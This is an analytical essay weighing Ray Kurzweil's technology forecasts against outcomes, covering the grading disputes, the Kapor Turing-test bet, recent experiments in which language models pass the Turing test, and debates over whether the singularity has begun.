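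## Kurzweil's forecasts as a test of the law

Kurzweil thought that most inventions fail because the inventor gets the timing wrong, so around 1980 he began collecting data on technology trends to decide when to launch his own projects. He went on to publish hundreds of dated predictions. These are a harder test of his law than a chart of past events, because he made them before he knew the outcomes.

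### What a correct forecast shows

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on more than the law. When he forecast that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009, he assumed that computing would get cheaper on schedule. He also assumed that he knew how much computing translation takes, that programmers could write the software, and that people would want it. A forecast can fail because any one of these assumptions is wrong, and it can also come true for reasons unrelated to the law.

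How much a correct forecast supports the law depends on how likely it was to come true anyway. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would be dramatically lighter and thinner within ten years. If a believer in the law would have given this a 95 percent chance, and someone who merely expected electronics to keep improving would have given it 90 percent, its coming true raises the odds in favour of the law by a factor of only 1.06. If they would have given it 50 and 5 percent, the odds would rise tenfold.

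Kurzweil's mid-1980s prediction that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998 was a better test. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess programs of that period improved fairly predictably as computers got faster, so the result followed almost directly from the trend in computing. He also takes credit for forecasting that decentralised communication would bring down the Soviet Union. That was a good guess, but trends in computing power don't determine when a government falls.

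### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent accuracy rate that he and his admirers still quote.

Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if he expected it to come true within a couple of years, so the 86 percent included predictions that had not yet come true. One of these 12 predictions was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He reached nearly a dozen by counting the processors in a person's phone, camera, headset, printer and desktop machine.

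Kurzweil defended this leniency by saying he had specified decades, not years. But he told Fortune (2017) that 78 percent of the predictions had been correct "exactly to the year".

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the predictions in the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports the grades from nine volunteers he recruited himself, only one of whom graded every prediction, and from a second group recruited through a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

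| Graders | Target year | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The remaining predictions were partly correct, in Kurzweil's grading, or impossible to decide, in the volunteers'.

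The number of predictions depends on how the grader divides the text. Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 in the same book and judged 102 of them (94 percent) correct or essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports this tally and calls scoring him "difficult and contentious". Splitting a prediction into parts can raise or lower his score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads stayed conventional. Armstrong's graders could mark the first half false and the second half true. But if three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, counting them separately gives him four mistakes instead of one.

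Some of the volunteers may also have been unaware of products that already existed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 86 and 42 percent. Kurzweil's score looks typical of people who grade their own work. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist, who did not rely on a law of accelerating returns, reports grading forecasts made in the 1990s and finding 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct, a total of 88 percent.

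Armstrong reasonably thought that even 30 percent was far better than chance, because most specific statements about the future turn out false. A stronger test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with those of an informed person writing in 1999 who expected steady progress, but nobody collected such predictions. The volunteers' scores therefore show that Kurzweil had some foresight, but not how much of it came from the law.

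### Computing, medicine and daily life

When Kurzweil's forecasts about computing hardware missed, they often came true late. He predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM's Sequoia reached the target in 2012. Critics called the forecast wildly wrong, while Kurzweil called it a few years off. Both descriptions fit, because a factor of eight is three doublings, which take three years at one doubling a year.

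For the same reason, Kurzweil can't dismiss long delays as unimportant. If a technology's capability doubles every year, a prediction that comes true ten years late overestimated that capability by a factor of about a thousand.

Some of Kurzweil's software predictions for 2019 came true at about the right time. They included the wide use of neural networks (programs that learn from examples), live captions for deaf people and translation apps in ordinary conversation. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had predicted software much better than hardware and biology, and that nobody could have extrapolated these advances from the translation and speech programs of 1999.

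His predictions about physical surroundings did much worse. All the volunteers who graded them rejected the forecasts of phone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images and of convincing artificial touch. Kurzweil said his prediction of self-driving cars by 2009 was wrong. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but most cars still need a driver. The highest-scoring prediction for 2019 was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which has nothing to do with accelerating technology.

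Kurzweil could say that cars and artificial touch are not purely information technologies. In his 2010 review, he mocked critics who extrapolated the number of blades on a razor, because razors are "not (yet)" an information technology. But he also wrote there that medicine had just become one, so by his own account his medical forecasts are fair tests of the law.

In 2016 Kurzweil said that from about 2029 medical progress would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. At a conference in April 2026 he gave the date as 2032, as 이 (2026) reported in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. He also said that people already get back four months for each year they live. At that rate, life expectancy would rise by more than three years in a decade. American life expectancy at birth was 78.7 years in 2010 and 78.4 in 2023, after a pandemic and a surge in overdose deaths. People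 with access to the best medicine may have gained more, but these figures show no sign of the acceleration he expects.

### Human-level intelligence by 2029

In 1999, Kurzweil made his most important forecast, that a machine will match human intelligence by 2029. He proposed to check this with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

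In РИА Новости's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), Kurzweil recalls that Stanford held a conference of about 1,000 people on the forecast, and that they expected it to come true in 100 years rather than 30. This is his own account, decades later, but expert surveys published around 2013 still put human-level AI near the middle of the century, later than his date. Those surveys may have leaned towards optimists. Fisher and Severini note that only 31 percent of the people approached in the more recent survey replied, and that most respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters.

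In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor argued mainly that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a life, which a machine could not convincingly fake.

Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A committee that includes Kapor or his representative chooses the judges.

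With only three judges, luck affects the result. If a machine fools each judge 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets the first condition in 35 percent of trials.

Kurzweil has also argued that he would be right in substance if a machine passed the Turing test in 2033, because critics such as Kapor thought he was wrong by centuries. That is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks machines will never pass, but it doesn't defend the law, because other people also expected human-level AI eventually and the law was supposed to predict when.

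### Machines that pass

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the first controlled experiment in which machines passed the three-party Turing test. They reported it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and in a longer version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). The first two studies used 126 students and 158 online workers. In each game, a participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which one they thought was the person.

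| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, without a character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, it seemed human more often than the actual humans did. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models also passed the Turing test in 15-minute conversations. Bergen said that the models won by making human-like mistakes, so the test increasingly measures how human a model seems instead of how intelligent it is.

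He also thought the models might need people to tell them how to seem human. A Finnish experiment suggests that this is less of an obstacle now. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had a model write the instructions given to ChatGPT 5.2. In 36 games, each lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who made a choice could be as high as two-thirds. In 23 exchanges the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and they were right in only 2.

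These results go against Kapor's argument. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least useful, probably because the models had read so much about it. Expert judges may do better, though. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

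The bet also allows two hours for each interview, while the median conversation in the five-minute studies had eight messages. Jones and Bergen's participants did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the machine's instructions, and well-prepared judges would use such tricks. Kurzweil himself rejected claims in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 people answering a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85 percent chance that a machine will pass under the bet's rules before 2030.

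Passing the Turing test would still not settle whether machines have human-level intelligence. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that some people think language models have passed and are intelligent, some think they have passed but are not intelligent, and some think they have not passed. Kurzweil now also sets the higher standard that a machine can do any job a person can.

At the end of 2026, AI is far above most people in some subjects and below a competent employee in others. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers, written by one of its models, on more than 370 outstanding problems. But every model fell short in Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work. Kurzweil's date is three years away. His forecast already looks far better than the hundred years he remembers the Stanford audience predicting, and his date may turn out to be slightly too late.

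### Whether he was right for the right reasons

Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain in fine detail, work out its algorithms and copy them into machines that ran on three-dimensional circuits of carbon nanotubes. AI developers instead used silicon chips to train large neural networks, which learned language from huge amounts of text without anyone having to decode the brain first. Kurzweil was right that neural networks would take up much of the world's computing.

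Kurzweil was also wrong about the price of computing. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 quadrillion calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. In 2025, $1,000 bought about a fiftieth of that. AI still arrived roughly on time, largely because developers spent far more than $1,000, but also because algorithms improved. A company that spends $100 million on hardware gets 100,000 times as much computing power as $1,000 buys.

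A defender can answer that the route doesn't matter, because the law allows for both new methods and rising spending. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits a 1991 interview in which Kurzweil said that cheaper digital electronics would make it practical to process speech, pictures and much else. The best argument for giving him credit is that neural networks, which researchers had worked on since the 1950s, became useful when computing became cheap and plentiful.

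But that supports a narrower idea than the law, that machines become intelligent when given enough computing power. It doesn't support a growth rate that keeps rising, since the price-performance of chips improved more slowly after 2000. The law also doesn't specify how much computing human-level intelligence takes. Kurzweil got that figure from a separate estimate of the brain's computing capacity, and nobody knows whether it was right.

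His forecast may also have helped itself come true. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has said that reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* influenced his expectation of human-level AI by about 2028. Researchers who believe in a date work towards it and raise money for it. Starting in the 1990s, chipmakers similarly used a shared industry roadmap to plan the next steps of Moore's law.

### Has the singularity begun?

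Several technology executives now say that the singularity has already started. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an August letter in which Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jack Clark of Anthropic have said much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says instead that humanity is in the "foothills" of the singularity.

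Most of these people use "singularity" more loosely than Kurzweil does. Clark follows the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and means the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines, and in March 2026 he still gave the date as 2045. If the executives are right and mean what he means, his forecast was almost twenty years too late.

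As evidence, Stripe reports that the number of companies formed through its service more than doubled, and that the typical new customer of 2026 earned 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures cover only Stripe's customers. Across the United States, the number of one-person businesses has grown by about 20 percent since 2025, but the formation of larger companies has barely changed, and national productivity figures in July were still in line with recent levels.

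The mathematics is stronger evidence for the kind of singularity Clark describes, because machines in that field are already producing results faster than people can understand them. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs that OpenAI published at once. Whether this spreads to other fields depends partly on how well they can check answers, since an error in a proof is much easier to find than an error in a management plan. It also depends on whether AI's contribution to its own development becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

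### The charge of inevitability

Fisher and Severini object less to the prediction of rapid change than to the claim that nothing can prevent it. They distinguish "strong transformationalists", who think AI will inevitably transform society, from weak ones, who think it probably will. They put Kurzweil, who has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", in the first group. They put Altman there too, because he wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and of an unstoppable future.

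The philosopher Nick Bostrom's weaker version depends on two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is possible. Fisher and Severini argue that the strong version treats these conditions as facts. The strong version also changes how people behave. A company or government that is sure superintelligence is coming has a strong reason to build it first, and the resulting race makes the prediction look correct.

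Kurzweil's best reply is that the trend in computing continued through two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War. No single decision stopped it, and if a company drops out today, its rivals are still competing. This is a good argument that progress in computing is hard to stop, but not that its pace is fixed. The rate of improvement has changed several times, and it can slow if investors lose interest or governments agree on limits. Airlines stopped flying supersonic airliners even though they were technically possible.

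Sceptics also treat trends as laws. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and forecast that it would level off at about 72 percent, though he called the forecast notional. By 2025 it was around 92 percent. Fisher and Severini say that such a curve suits a quantity with a natural ceiling, such as a percentage of the population, and that applying it to the whole of history assumes what it is meant to prove.

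Some sceptical arguments were also about AI's abilities, and these now look weaker. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that AI trained on human behaviour will not outperform people at tasks with no good measure of success. OpenAI's proofs refute the broader belief that a machine trained on human writing can only repeat what people already know, but they do not refute Acemoglu's argument, because mathematics has a very clear measure of success.
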